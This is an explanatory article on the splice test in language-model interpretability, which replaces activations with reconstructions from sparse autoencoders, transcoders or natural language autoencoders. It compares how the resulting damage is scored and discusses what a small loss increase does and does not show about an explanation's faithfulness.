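# Splicing reconstructed activations back into a model as a test of explanation faithfulness

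## What the splice test is and what it is meant to show

The splice test checks tools that explain what happens inside a neural network. As a network runs, it holds its intermediate results as lists of numbers called *activations*. An *explainer* translates an activation into a form that people can study, such as a short list of features or a paragraph of English, and then rebuilds the numbers from that form alone. The rebuilt version is the *reconstruction*. To run the test, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction while the network is running, let the network finish, and measure how much its output changes. A small change means that the reconstruction kept most of what the later parts of the network needed, at least on the text in the test.

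Researchers often report a small change as evidence that the explainer is *faithful*, a word with at least three meanings in this literature. The test measures one of them directly, but how much it bears on the others is disputed.

### Inside a language model

The networks in question are mostly language models. A language model works on *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and, given a stretch of text, outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give a compact description of the usual design, the transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a series of *layers*, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, short for multilayer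 perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

x_mid = x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model converts it into next-token probabilities.

Any of these vectors can serve as the activation in a splice test, but the choice affects how much information has to pass through the replacement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that the residual stream holds accumulated information, while an attention or MLP output is the contribution of a single component. If researchers replace the residual stream at some layer, everything the model has computed so far at that position has to pass through the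 replacement, whereas replacing one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is *cross-entropy*. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in *nats*. A probability of 1 gives 0 nats, one half gives ln 2, or about 0.69, and 1 in 100 gives about 4.6. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

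### Three families of explainer

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) writes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero; W, b and c are learned weights; and each d is one direction, called a feature. Training minimises the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on large coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. The objective has no term for readability. People interpret the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and one of the 4,096 features in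 their main dictionary responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

A *transcoder* has nearly the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise the squared distance between MLP(x) and TC(x), again with a sparsity penalty. Its "reconstruction" is this predicted output, so it can replace the MLP's computation rather than just re-describe the result. This lets researchers trace paths from feature to feature through the MLP, which is harder with SAEs because each SAE feature typically depends on a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a *replacement model*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model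 using cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the explanation is ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and returns a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted both from copies of the model under study and trained them together to make the returned vector as close as possible to the original. They reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is exact recovery. FVE compares vectors without splicing anything into the model, but the splice test also applies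 to an NLA because the reconstructor returns a vector of the right shape. The researchers scaled the activations these NLAs work on to length 1, so anyone splicing a reconstruction back in has to undo the scaling first.

### The procedure

The test goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a passage and record its next-token probabilities.
2. At the chosen layer, capture the activation h at each position under test.
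3. Give h to the explainer, which turns it into an explanation and the explanation into ĥ. (A transcoder takes the MLP's input at this step and returns a predicted output.)
4. Run the model on the same passage again, and at the chosen layer write ĥ in place of h.
5. Let the remaining layers run on ĥ with their weights unchanged.
6. Compare the new output with the recorded one.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the combination of model and explainer an "SAE-based proxy". The name is fair because the spliced model is a second model, identical to the original except at one point, and the test measures how well it can stand in for the original.

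The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". If the original model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.80 (a loss of 0.22 nats) and the spliced model gives it 0.60 (a loss of 0.51), the *loss increase* on this token is 0.29 nats. (These numbers are invented.) A poor reconstruction will sometimes raise the probability of the right answer by luck, so researchers average the loss increase over a large dataset. They also tend to replace the activation at every position in a passage. When Dunefsky and colleagues test a transcoder, for instance, they replace the whole MLP sublayer and compare the mean loss before and after. Errors can build up when every position is replaced, because attention in the later layers draws on many altered positions at once.

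The splice throws away the *error term*, e = h − ĥ. Adding e back to ĥ would restore h exactly, and therefore the original output, however bad the explainer. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping e in experiments where researchers edit one feature and watch what changes, because otherwise the effect of the edit gets mixed up with damage from the reconstruction. The splice test leaves e out because it is meant to measure that damage.

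Squared error between h and ĥ takes much less compute than the splice test, and explainers are usually trained on it anyway. But it weights every direction in activation space equally, and the later layers do not. For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the later layers use only the first. A reconstruction of (3, 2) has a squared error of 4 but leaves the output unchanged, while a reconstruction of (2, 4) has a squared error of 1 and changes the output.

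An ordinary SAE trains only on activations, and Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to what the network does. Training does not use the rest of the model's response to those features, so measuring that response is a better, more independent check than measuring again the quantity the SAE was trained to minimise.

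### Three things that "faithful" can mean

The Dallas prompt comes from a real experiment, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as its benchmark for a good test of an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So there is decent evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. We can now consider what would happen if we spliced various explainers into the model.

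*Behavioural faithfulness* means the spliced model's outputs match the original's. If "Austin" and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the explainer is behaviourally faithful on this prompt. The splice test measures this directly, on whatever text the researchers chose.

*Descriptive faithfulness* means that the explanation's claims about the activation are true. Suppose an NLA produces the text "a question about Houston, asking for the state capital" for the Dallas prompt, which never mentions Houston. A reconstructor given this text may well return a vector with a strong Texas component, and the later layers would then produce "Austin" as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind. For example, given text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king of that dynasty whom the text does not mention. Conversely, "a question about American geography"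 is a true description of the Dallas prompt, but a reconstruction from those words would probably lose the Texas component, and the model would no longer answer "Austin".

The two properties are even easier to separate with an SAE. The SAE computes its reconstruction from the numerical code z, without using the labels that people attach to the features, so changing the Texas feature's label to "Belgium" would leave the splice score exactly the same.

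*Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the explainer computes its result by the same steps as the model. The question matters most for transcoders, because a transcoder replaces a computation. A replacement model might produce a perfect output on the prompt using a feature that links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" as a memorised association, with no intermediate step representing Texas. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which turn the same jumbled list into the same sorted list by different steps. Šekrst and Geld conclude that comparing a replacement model's outputs with the original's supports conclusions about the original only to the extent that outputs can distinguish between mechanisms. The swap to California goes further because it tests a prediction about the effect of changing the intermediate step,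 which a model with the shortcut lacks. Other methods also go further than comparing outputs, including causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that a proposed explanation treats as equivalent.

Authors don't agree on which of these properties the unqualified word "faithfulness" should name, so two papers can both report high faithfulness and have measured quite different things. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for the loss difference. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how reconstruction quality came to be the faithfulness test for NLAs, but applies the word only to individual claims in the text and explicitly excludes whether the text describes the model's downstream computation. Šekrst and Geld count an explanation as faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state really plays in producing the output, which combines the descriptive and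 mechanistic senses. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate mechanistic faithfulness from the quality of a feature's description and from its usefulness on a task, and they see nothing in the definitions that guarantees these go together.

Most people who read explanations presumably care about descriptive and mechanistic faithfulness, because they want to know what the activation represents and how the model uses it. Behavioural faithfulness is easier to measure, since it needs no ground truth beyond the original model's output. If the reconstruction makes the model's predictions much worse, the explainer has lost something the model was using, but it is harder to draw a conclusion from a good result.

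### Where the test came from

The idea is older than SAEs for language models. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers of images and short texts. Earlier researchers had explained such classifiers with *concepts*, directions in activation space that stand for something like a grass texture or an oval head. Even if each concept in a set mattered to the classifier, the set could leave out most of what the classifier used. Yeh and colleagues wanted to measure how much a set left out.

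Their method cuts the classifier in two at an intermediate layer. For each input they compute how strongly the activation points along each concept, setting weak values to zero, and they keep only those scores. A small network g, with 500 hidden units, maps the scores back into activation space, and the unchanged second half of the classifier turns the result into a prediction. The *completeness score* is then

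(best accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original classifier − chance accuracy)

A score of 0 means that the concepts support no better accuracy than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they support the classifier's full accuracy. Yeh and colleagues kept the second half of the original classifier rather than training a new network to predict labels directly from concept scores. They did this partly because training g alone takes less compute, and partly because it ties the score to the architecture and weights of the model under study. The later splice test also keeps the second half of the original model.

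They give an example of why importance and sufficiency differ. Suppose the input is a row of independent coin flips and the model outputs whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows every flip but one can do no better than chance, so a set of concepts covering all but one flip has a completeness of 0. Adding the last flip raises it to 1. With real classifiers, a partial set of concepts could still score high. On a film-review classifier with an accuracy of 0.9, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which is an accuracy of about 0.89 if chance is one half.

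The completeness score compares predictions with the correct labels, whereas the current splice test compares the spliced model with the original one. g is trained for accuracy, so the vector it returns need not resemble the original activation. With 500 hidden units, g can contribute to that accuracy itself, and a high score does not show how much came from g and how much from the concepts. This concern is greater for an NLA, whose reconstructor is a large part of a language model.

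Two papers introduced the test for SAEs on language models in the autumn of 2023, but neither emphasised it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mention it in their limitations section as confirmation that their dictionaries do not capture everything in an activation. They replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their SAE's reconstruction. Perplexity on a large text corpus rose from 25 to 40, a loss increase of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats, which is large for a splice at one layer. They suggested training future SAEs to minimise the change in the model's output rather than the squared error.

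Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations in their one-layer model with reconstructions. This raised the loss 21% as much as setting those activations to zero would have, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They introduced the matter as "the question we're least able to answer" and asked readers to treat the numbers with considerable caution. This was mainly because they expected a long tail of features, so each further gain in recovered loss would need more features than the last. They also doubted that every feature was cleanly interpretable. Separate evidence about single features persuaded them that the 79% was meaningful. For example, removing the Arabic-script feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

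They also suggested a stricter version of the test, in which the spliced activation would come from the written explanations of the features instead of from the numerical code. A language model would read each feature's explanation and predict how active the feature should be on each token. This would have tested the explanations themselves, but by their estimate, simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000. An NLA avoids this expense by describing the whole activation in one piece of text, and its reconstruction depends on the words that people read.

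## How the damage is scored

A splice test produces two losses, one from the original model and one from the spliced model. Researchers turn these into several scores, and the same result can look excellent on one score and mediocre on another.

In 2024 Joseph Bloom released an SAE for the residual stream at each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, an open language model. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports a loss of about 3.3 nats for the original model and between 3.32 and 3.57 with a single SAE spliced in, depending on the layer. The table uses the highest of these losses, rounded to 3.6. Some scores also need the loss after ablation, for which the table uses invented values of 12.0 nats with the residual stream set to zero and 5.0 with it set to its average.

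| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | 3.6 − 3.3 | 0.3 nats |
| Rise in perplexity | e^0.3 − 1 | 35% |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (3.6 − 12.0) / (3.3 − 12.0) | 96.6% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (3.6 − 5.0) / (3.3 − 5.0) | 82.4% |
| Ratio score | 2 − 3.6/3.3 | 0.909 |

### Loss increase

The loss increase is the simplest of these measures, and it needs no baseline. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the "splice cost". The proportional rise in perplexity gives the same information, since adding 0.3 nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by 1.35 whatever the starting loss.

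The score depends on the test text as well as the explainer. Bloom tested his SAEs on passages of up to 128 tokens. When another researcher tried them on longer passages, the spliced loss at one early layer was 6.45 nats, which would make the SAE close to useless. Their results agreed once both used 128 tokens. The score also depends on the tokenizer, because a model that splits text into longer tokens has more to predict at each step. As a result, 0.3 nats per token is not the same amount of damage in models with different tokenizers.

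It is also hard to tell whether 0.3 nats is a lot. As a rough comparison, the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models in the open Pythia family differ by about 0.3 nats on the Pile, a large collection of text. If that carries over to GPT-2 small, which has a different tokenizer and whose figures come from different text, splicing in one SAE does about as much harm as making the model seven times smaller, which sounds much worse than "96.6% recovered".

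### Loss recovered

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that also scores SAEs in several other ways, define loss recovered as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H* is the spliced loss, H_orig the original loss and H₀ the loss after zero ablation. A score of 1 means that the spliced model predicts as well as the original, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the ablated model. The same formula can be written as

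1 − (H* − H_orig) / (H₀ − H_orig)

so the score is 1 minus the loss increase as a share of the damage from ablation. If two explainers replace the same activation in the same model on the same text, the denominator is the same for both, and loss recovered ranks them exactly as the loss increase does. Researchers who use the score to compare SAE designs defend it on these grounds, and they are right about that use. The trouble starts when people read the score as an absolute grade, or compare it across layers, models or papers.

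Zero ablation of the residual stream is extremely destructive because it deletes everything the model has computed so far at that position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is better than the ablated loss of 12.0. Almost any explanation scores well against such a baseline. In the example, an explainer that ignored its input and always returned the average activation would have a spliced loss of 5.0. Its loss recovered would be (5.0 − 12.0) / (3.3 − 12.0), or about 80%, even though its explanation would have no content.

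Zero ablation is still common, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation instead, averaging over each batch of text. It argues that a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive and can disrupt how they track word positions, so part of the ablation damage comes from the unusual input rather than the missing information. With mean ablation, the useless explainer above scores 0, which seems right. But researchers then have to say which text they averaged over, and a single average vector is still an easy baseline to beat. An SAE that has learned little is a harder one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed close to their random initial values came close to fully trained ones on spliced loss and KL divergence.

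The baseline also changes with the part of the model under test. Setting one MLP's output to zero does far less harm than zeroing the residual stream, so the ablated loss is much lower. Suppose that ablating an MLP raises the loss by 0.4 nats and replacing its output with a reconstruction raises it by 0.08. Loss recovered is then 80%, well below the 96.6% in the table, although the damage is about a quarter as large. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the MLP in their one-layer model, which is not comparable to the high nineties that are common for residual-stream SAEs.

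Scores near 1 can also hide large differences between SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports loss recovered of 0.99999 for one SAE and 0.99829 for another. Both round to 100%, but the second SAE's shortfall from 1 is more than 100 times as large. The first SAE also had about 6% of its features active at a time, against 0.2% for the second, and having more active features makes reconstruction easier. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at a range of sparsities, from about 20 to 200 active features per token, and comparing designs across that range. They regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

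Fraction of variance explained has the same weakness, since it divides an error by a baseline that can be enormous. Delisle and Tan studied models in which a few very large activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, explained 99.96% of the variance, mostly by reconstructing that one direction accurately, but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

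### The ratio score

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, avoids ablation altogether by dividing the loss increase by the original loss:

1 − (L_recon − L_orig) / L_orig = 2 − L_recon / L_orig

L_recon is the loss with the reconstructed activations spliced in. A score of 1 means no damage, 0 means the loss has doubled, and the score can go below 0. Anyone can calculate the score from two numbers that most papers report. Dividing one loss by the other also removes the tokenizer problem, since a change in token length affects both.

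But the score is zero when the loss doubles, and doubling has no special significance, so the zero point is arbitrary. The score also depends on how good the model was to begin with. An increase of 0.3 nats gives 0.909 for a model with a loss of 3.3 and 0.80 for a model with a loss of 1.5. The log includes a warning about this in its comparison of two Pythia models. With 8 active features per token, SAEs at a middle layer scored 0.340 on the smaller model and 0.235 on the larger one, meaning that the larger model's spliced loss was 76.5% above the original. Yet the larger model's SAE explained 96% of the variance, against 81% for the smaller model's. Some of this was due to short training. In a later check with 32 active features and ten times as much training data, both scores rose to about 0.9 and the larger model scored slightly higher.

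This score appears in the log as "CE_rec", for cross-entropy recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses "CE recovered" for the zero-ablation version, and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses it for the mean-ablation version. In the GPT-2 example, "CE recovered" could therefore mean 0.909, 0.966 or 0.824.

### Compute-equivalent loss

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has objected that loss recovered makes it impossible to tell how good a reconstruction is. A reader would need the original loss and the ablated loss to undo the calculation, and papers don't always give them. His second objection also applies to the plain loss increase. The lower a model's loss already is, the more training it takes to lower it further, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats undoes far more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0. He suggested asking how much compute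 it would take to train a model from scratch to the spliced model's loss. He estimated that most SAEs of the time left a model with the loss it would reach using 1% to 10% of its original training compute, or less.

The best result Bushnaq knew of came from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who had proposed this way of scoring in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. With the SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In a footnote they report a loss recovered of 98.2% for the same SAE, using zero ablation, and the contrast between the two figures illustrates Bushnaq's point well.

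The calculation relies on a *scaling law*, a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute C. A common form is

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

where E is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute, and K and γ describe how fast it gets there. Solving for compute at both losses and dividing gives the fraction of the original compute that the spliced model is "worth":

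((L_orig − E) / (L_spliced − E))^(1/γ)

People who train language models use the same idea for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to decide whether a change to the training recipe is worth keeping. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure the harm from repeating training data, and finds that a 2 to 4% increase in loss can correspond to losing a large amount of compute, depending on the model's position on the curve.

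The fit in that last paper has γ = 0.317. With this exponent and an assumed floor of 1.0 nats, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is equivalent to cutting compute to 11% of its original value, while a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting it to 66%. So Bushnaq is right about the direction of the effect, and the effect is large.

Unfortunately the answer also depends heavily on the floor, which researchers have to extrapolate. The same paper's fit puts it at 2.365. Borrowing the whole curve for the GPT-2 example, where the loss goes from 3.3 to 3.6, gives 42% of the original compute. If the floor were 2.0 the answer would be 52%, and if it were 3.0 it would be 11%. (None of these is an estimate for GPT-2 small, since the curve comes from other models and other text.)

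Researchers who replied to Bushnaq, and others who had discussed the idea earlier, mostly agreed that zero ablation gives misleadingly high numbers, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Some supported the compute-equivalent score. Others said that finding the right curve for a given model is difficult and that they would rather report the loss increase. Some objected that the score takes extra compute because it requires information about smaller models as well as the one under study. Others answered that smaller models take little compute by comparison and that many model families already include them. A more basic reply was that an SAE might be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, in which case researchers should judge it by how well it does the job they want it for.

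It seems best to use the compute-equivalent score to convey scale where a good scaling law exists, and to always publish the original, spliced and ablated losses, because readers can calculate most of the other scores from them. The 10% for GPT-4 doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of what GPT-4 knows, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, and a spliced GPT-4 probably has different gaps from a smaller model that was trained normally.

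### KL divergence

All the scores so far depend only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the two models' full lists of probabilities. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and p̂(v) is the spliced model's, then at each position

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / p̂(v))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The expected loss increase is almost the same expression:

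loss increase = Σ q(v) · ln(p(v) / p̂(v))

where q(v) is how often token v really comes next in that context. Both average the same log ratio, but KL weights it by what the original model expected and the loss increase weights it by what happens. They agree if the original model's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise they can come apart.

Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, ever follow a certain phrase, each half of the time. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the spliced model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Each model overestimates one token's probability by 0.1 and underestimates the other's by 0.1, so both have a loss of 0.714 nats. The loss increase is therefore zero, even though the splice has reversed the model's preference. The KL divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.6), or 0.081 nats.

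Splicing can even lower the loss. If the original model gives probability 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.1 to the right one, and the spliced model gives 0.5 to each, the loss on that token drops by 1.61 nats while the KL divergence is 0.37. *Prisma* (2025), which describes a toolkit for studying image and video models, reports that splicing SAEs into some layers of CLIP, an image model, lowered its loss, with larger drops in later layers. The paper suggests that the SAEs may remove noise but does not settle the mechanism. For language models, *C²R* (2026) treats any loss recovered of 1 or more as full recovery, which includes cases where the spliced model predicts better than the original. KL divergence would still detect the change in those cases, because it is positive whenever the two models' output distributions differ.

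KL has its own scale problem. A value of 0.081 nats means little by itself, so some papers normalise it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) follows SAEBench in using

1 − KL(original, spliced) / KL(original, zero-ablated)

which brings back the zero-ablation baseline and the flattering scores that come with it. KL in raw nats also does not solve the problem that Bushnaq raised, since the same divergence may mean more lost structure in a strong model than in a weak one.

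For ordinary SAEs the choice may matter less than these examples suggest. Gao and colleagues measured both quantities and found that each followed a smooth power law in the squared reconstruction error, as long as they fixed the number of active features and varied only the dictionary size. An SAE that does well on one will then usually do well on the other.

### Generated continuations

Another approach is to compare the text that the original and spliced models generate. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) tested several sparse replacements for MLP layers, including transcoders and its own Mixture of Decoders. The original model and a copy with a replacement layer spliced in both continued the first four words of each of 512 text snippets for 32 tokens. The score is the percentage of snippets for which the two models' continuations are still identical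 after n tokens.

They call this "a rather punishing task", because after the first different token the two models continue different texts. If the models agreed on each token independently with probability 0.98, about half of the continuations would match for all 32 tokens, and with probability 0.9 about 3% would. In one of their examples, GPT-2 wrote that a federal court had ordered the Department of Justice to pay $1.5 million. With a transcoder spliced in, it wrote that the court had ordered the department to stop using a search warrant.

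This score tests the spliced model on text it generates itself, where errors can build up, and anyone can inspect the results. But it is an erratic measure of damage. When the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny shift in probabilities is enough to change the text if the top two tokens are nearly tied, while a drop in the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 changes nothing if it still ranks first. Oldfield and colleagues use the score alongside the spliced loss, which is probably the right way to use it.

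### How much of the output should an explainer match?

The choice between KL and loss depends partly on what an explainer is for, and interpretability researchers disagree about this. Some hold that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's probabilities. They consider loss the wrong measure because it compares the spliced model with the text, rather than with the original model that the explainer is meant to explain.

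Others prefer to score by the loss increase because they doubt that every difference between the two models needs explaining. The loss increase captures differences in the probability of the correct token. If the original model gives that token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the explainer has very likely missed something that the model learned for a reason. If the models differ only in how they spread probability over wrong tokens, the difference may be noise, and using features to reproduce it doesn't make an SAE any better.

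People who hold this second view have admitted that a confidently wrong model is an awkward case for it. Someone might want to know why the model made its mistake, and an explainer that turns that mistake into another, or into the right answer, doesn't help. KL also partly addresses the worry about noise. It weights each token by the original model's probability, so changes among tokens that the model gave very low probability have little effect on the score. Measuring how much of the remaining divergence is noise would take a baseline for how far the outputs move under disturbances that don't matter.

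KL is the more direct measure of behavioural faithfulness. The loss increase shows only whether the explainer kept the information that makes the model good at prediction.

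## What a small loss increase establishes

Suppose that researchers splice a reconstruction into a model and the loss rises by only 0.01 nats. They may well conclude that the explanation behind the reconstruction is faithful. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The loss barely rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
2. So the reconstruction keeps what the later layers use.
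3. So the explanation contains what the later layers use, since the explainer built the reconstruction from the explanation alone.
4. So the explanation is faithful.

A small loss increase supports the claim about the reconstruction, within limits. The claim about what the explanation contains then follows almost by definition, but in a weaker sense than most readers would expect. The final conclusion follows only if "faithfulness" means behavioural faithfulness, which is what the test measured.

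### From the loss to the explanation

A small loss increase suggests only that the reconstruction preserves what the later layers use to predict the next token in the test text. Even this inference can fail if the reconstruction loses information that the later layers can get from somewhere else. This is a serious concern when researchers replace the output of a single MLP, but much less of one when they replace the whole residual stream at every position.

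After training, the decoder is a fixed function, so the same explanation always produces the same vector. Anything in the reconstruction that varies between passages must therefore come from the explanation. But the explanation may hold that information in a form only the decoder can use. Suppose an explainer writes catalogue numbers and its decoder holds a huge table of activations. For the Dallas prompt, the explainer writes "item 4,071", the decoder looks up that entry, and the model answers "Austin". The explanation identifies the right activation, but a reader learns nothing about Texas from it. Real decoders have less room to memorise, though one that starts as a copy of the model under study can supply a lot of information that isn't in the explanation.

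"Item 4,071" contains no claim about Texas that could be true or false, so descriptive faithfulness hardly applies to it. When an explanation does contain claims, a decoder can still produce a good vector from a false one, as in the example of the prompt "about Houston". A small loss increase doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness either, because different mechanisms can produce equal outputs. The test also measures only whether the explanation is sufficient. The explanation might contain a great deal that the model never uses, which researchers can check with a test of necessity, removing parts of the explanation and looking for damage.

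A good splice score shows at most that, at the tested site and on text like the test text, the explanation is enough for the rest of the model to predict the next token almost as well, on average, as it did with the original activations. This rules out explanations that leave out most of what the model was using to predict.

### A certificate for the average

Even this conclusion goes beyond the data, since researchers test only a sample of text. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (June 2026), Dibyanayan Bandyopadhyay and Asif Ekbal derive a *certificate* to work out how far a result on the sample generalises. The certificate is an upper limit on the original model's loss over all text from the same source, calculated using the spliced model.

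The proof requires a loss that cannot be infinite, so it uses an equal mix of the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Losses are in bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For the open model Llama-3-8B, the loss of this mix always lies between about 1 and 18 bits, a range of Δ ≈ 17.0.

Before the test, they run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of separate text and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 most active on a token. This collection is the *pool*. Then they measure three quantities on N new passages of 32 tokens each:

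- The *proxy loss* is the loss of the spliced model when the SAE may use only features from the pool.
- The *gap* is the size of the difference between the original and spliced losses on a passage, whichever is larger, averaged over the passages.
- The *mismatch rate* is how often the SAE would have used a feature from outside the pool.

The certificate is

original loss ≤ proxy loss + gap + Δ · mismatch rate + margin

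margin = 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the accepted probability of error, here 0.05. The reasoning behind it is short. The original model's loss cannot exceed the spliced model's by more than the gap between them. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes the loss only when there is a mismatch, and then by at most Δ. The margin covers sampling error in the three measurements and shrinks as N grows. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, with 10,000 passages, the terms are

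6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The next table gives the main results for three models, all in bits.

| Model | Layer | Passages | Original loss | Proxy loss | Certificate | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

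Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, and all three are. (The numbers of passages come from a stricter version, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. It first beat uniform guessing at these sample sizes. They acknowledge that ordinary certification doesn't need it.)

A certificate can beat uniform guessing even when the spliced model is much worse than the original. If the spliced model does worse on every passage, the gap is the spliced loss minus the original loss. With unlimited data and no mismatches, the certificate then approaches twice the spliced loss minus the original loss. For Llama-3-8B, this stays below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing as long as the spliced loss is below about 11.1 bits, which is more than double the original loss. At layer 20, the spliced and original models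 have the same most likely next token only 36% of the time, but the certificate is still non-vacuous given enough passages.

For the SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, no amount of data would bring the certificate below the loss of uniform guessing. With the layer 4 reconstruction, the spliced model's loss is 15.7 bits, which is barely better than guessing. This may be partly due to the set-up, because these SAEs were trained with 192 active features per token and the experiment kept only 64, to treat all three models alike. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

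A direct bound on the original model, without an SAE, is tighter: 5.50 bits for Llama-3-8B with 10,000 passages. The proof includes the SAE because the resulting certificate can be low only if the spliced model predicts well and stays close to the original. For interpreting splice tests, the most useful part of the proof is probably the bound on the gap alone. In the layer 30 example, this bound puts the average gap over all such text at no more than about 1.15 bits with 95% probability, compared with a measured gap of 0.915 bits.

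A small loss increase is evidence only about prediction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say their use of "faithfulness" does not extend to "semantic or causal interpretability of individual features". In one experiment, they kept each token's coefficients but reassigned them to different features, using one fixed random shuffle, and the gap grew substantially in all three models. So the learned match between coefficients and directions matters for prediction, but as they point out, a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

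### The identity map

An explainer could return the activation itself as the explanation and copy it into the reconstruction. This explainer, the *identity map*, would score perfectly on every metric, but nobody would learn anything from it.

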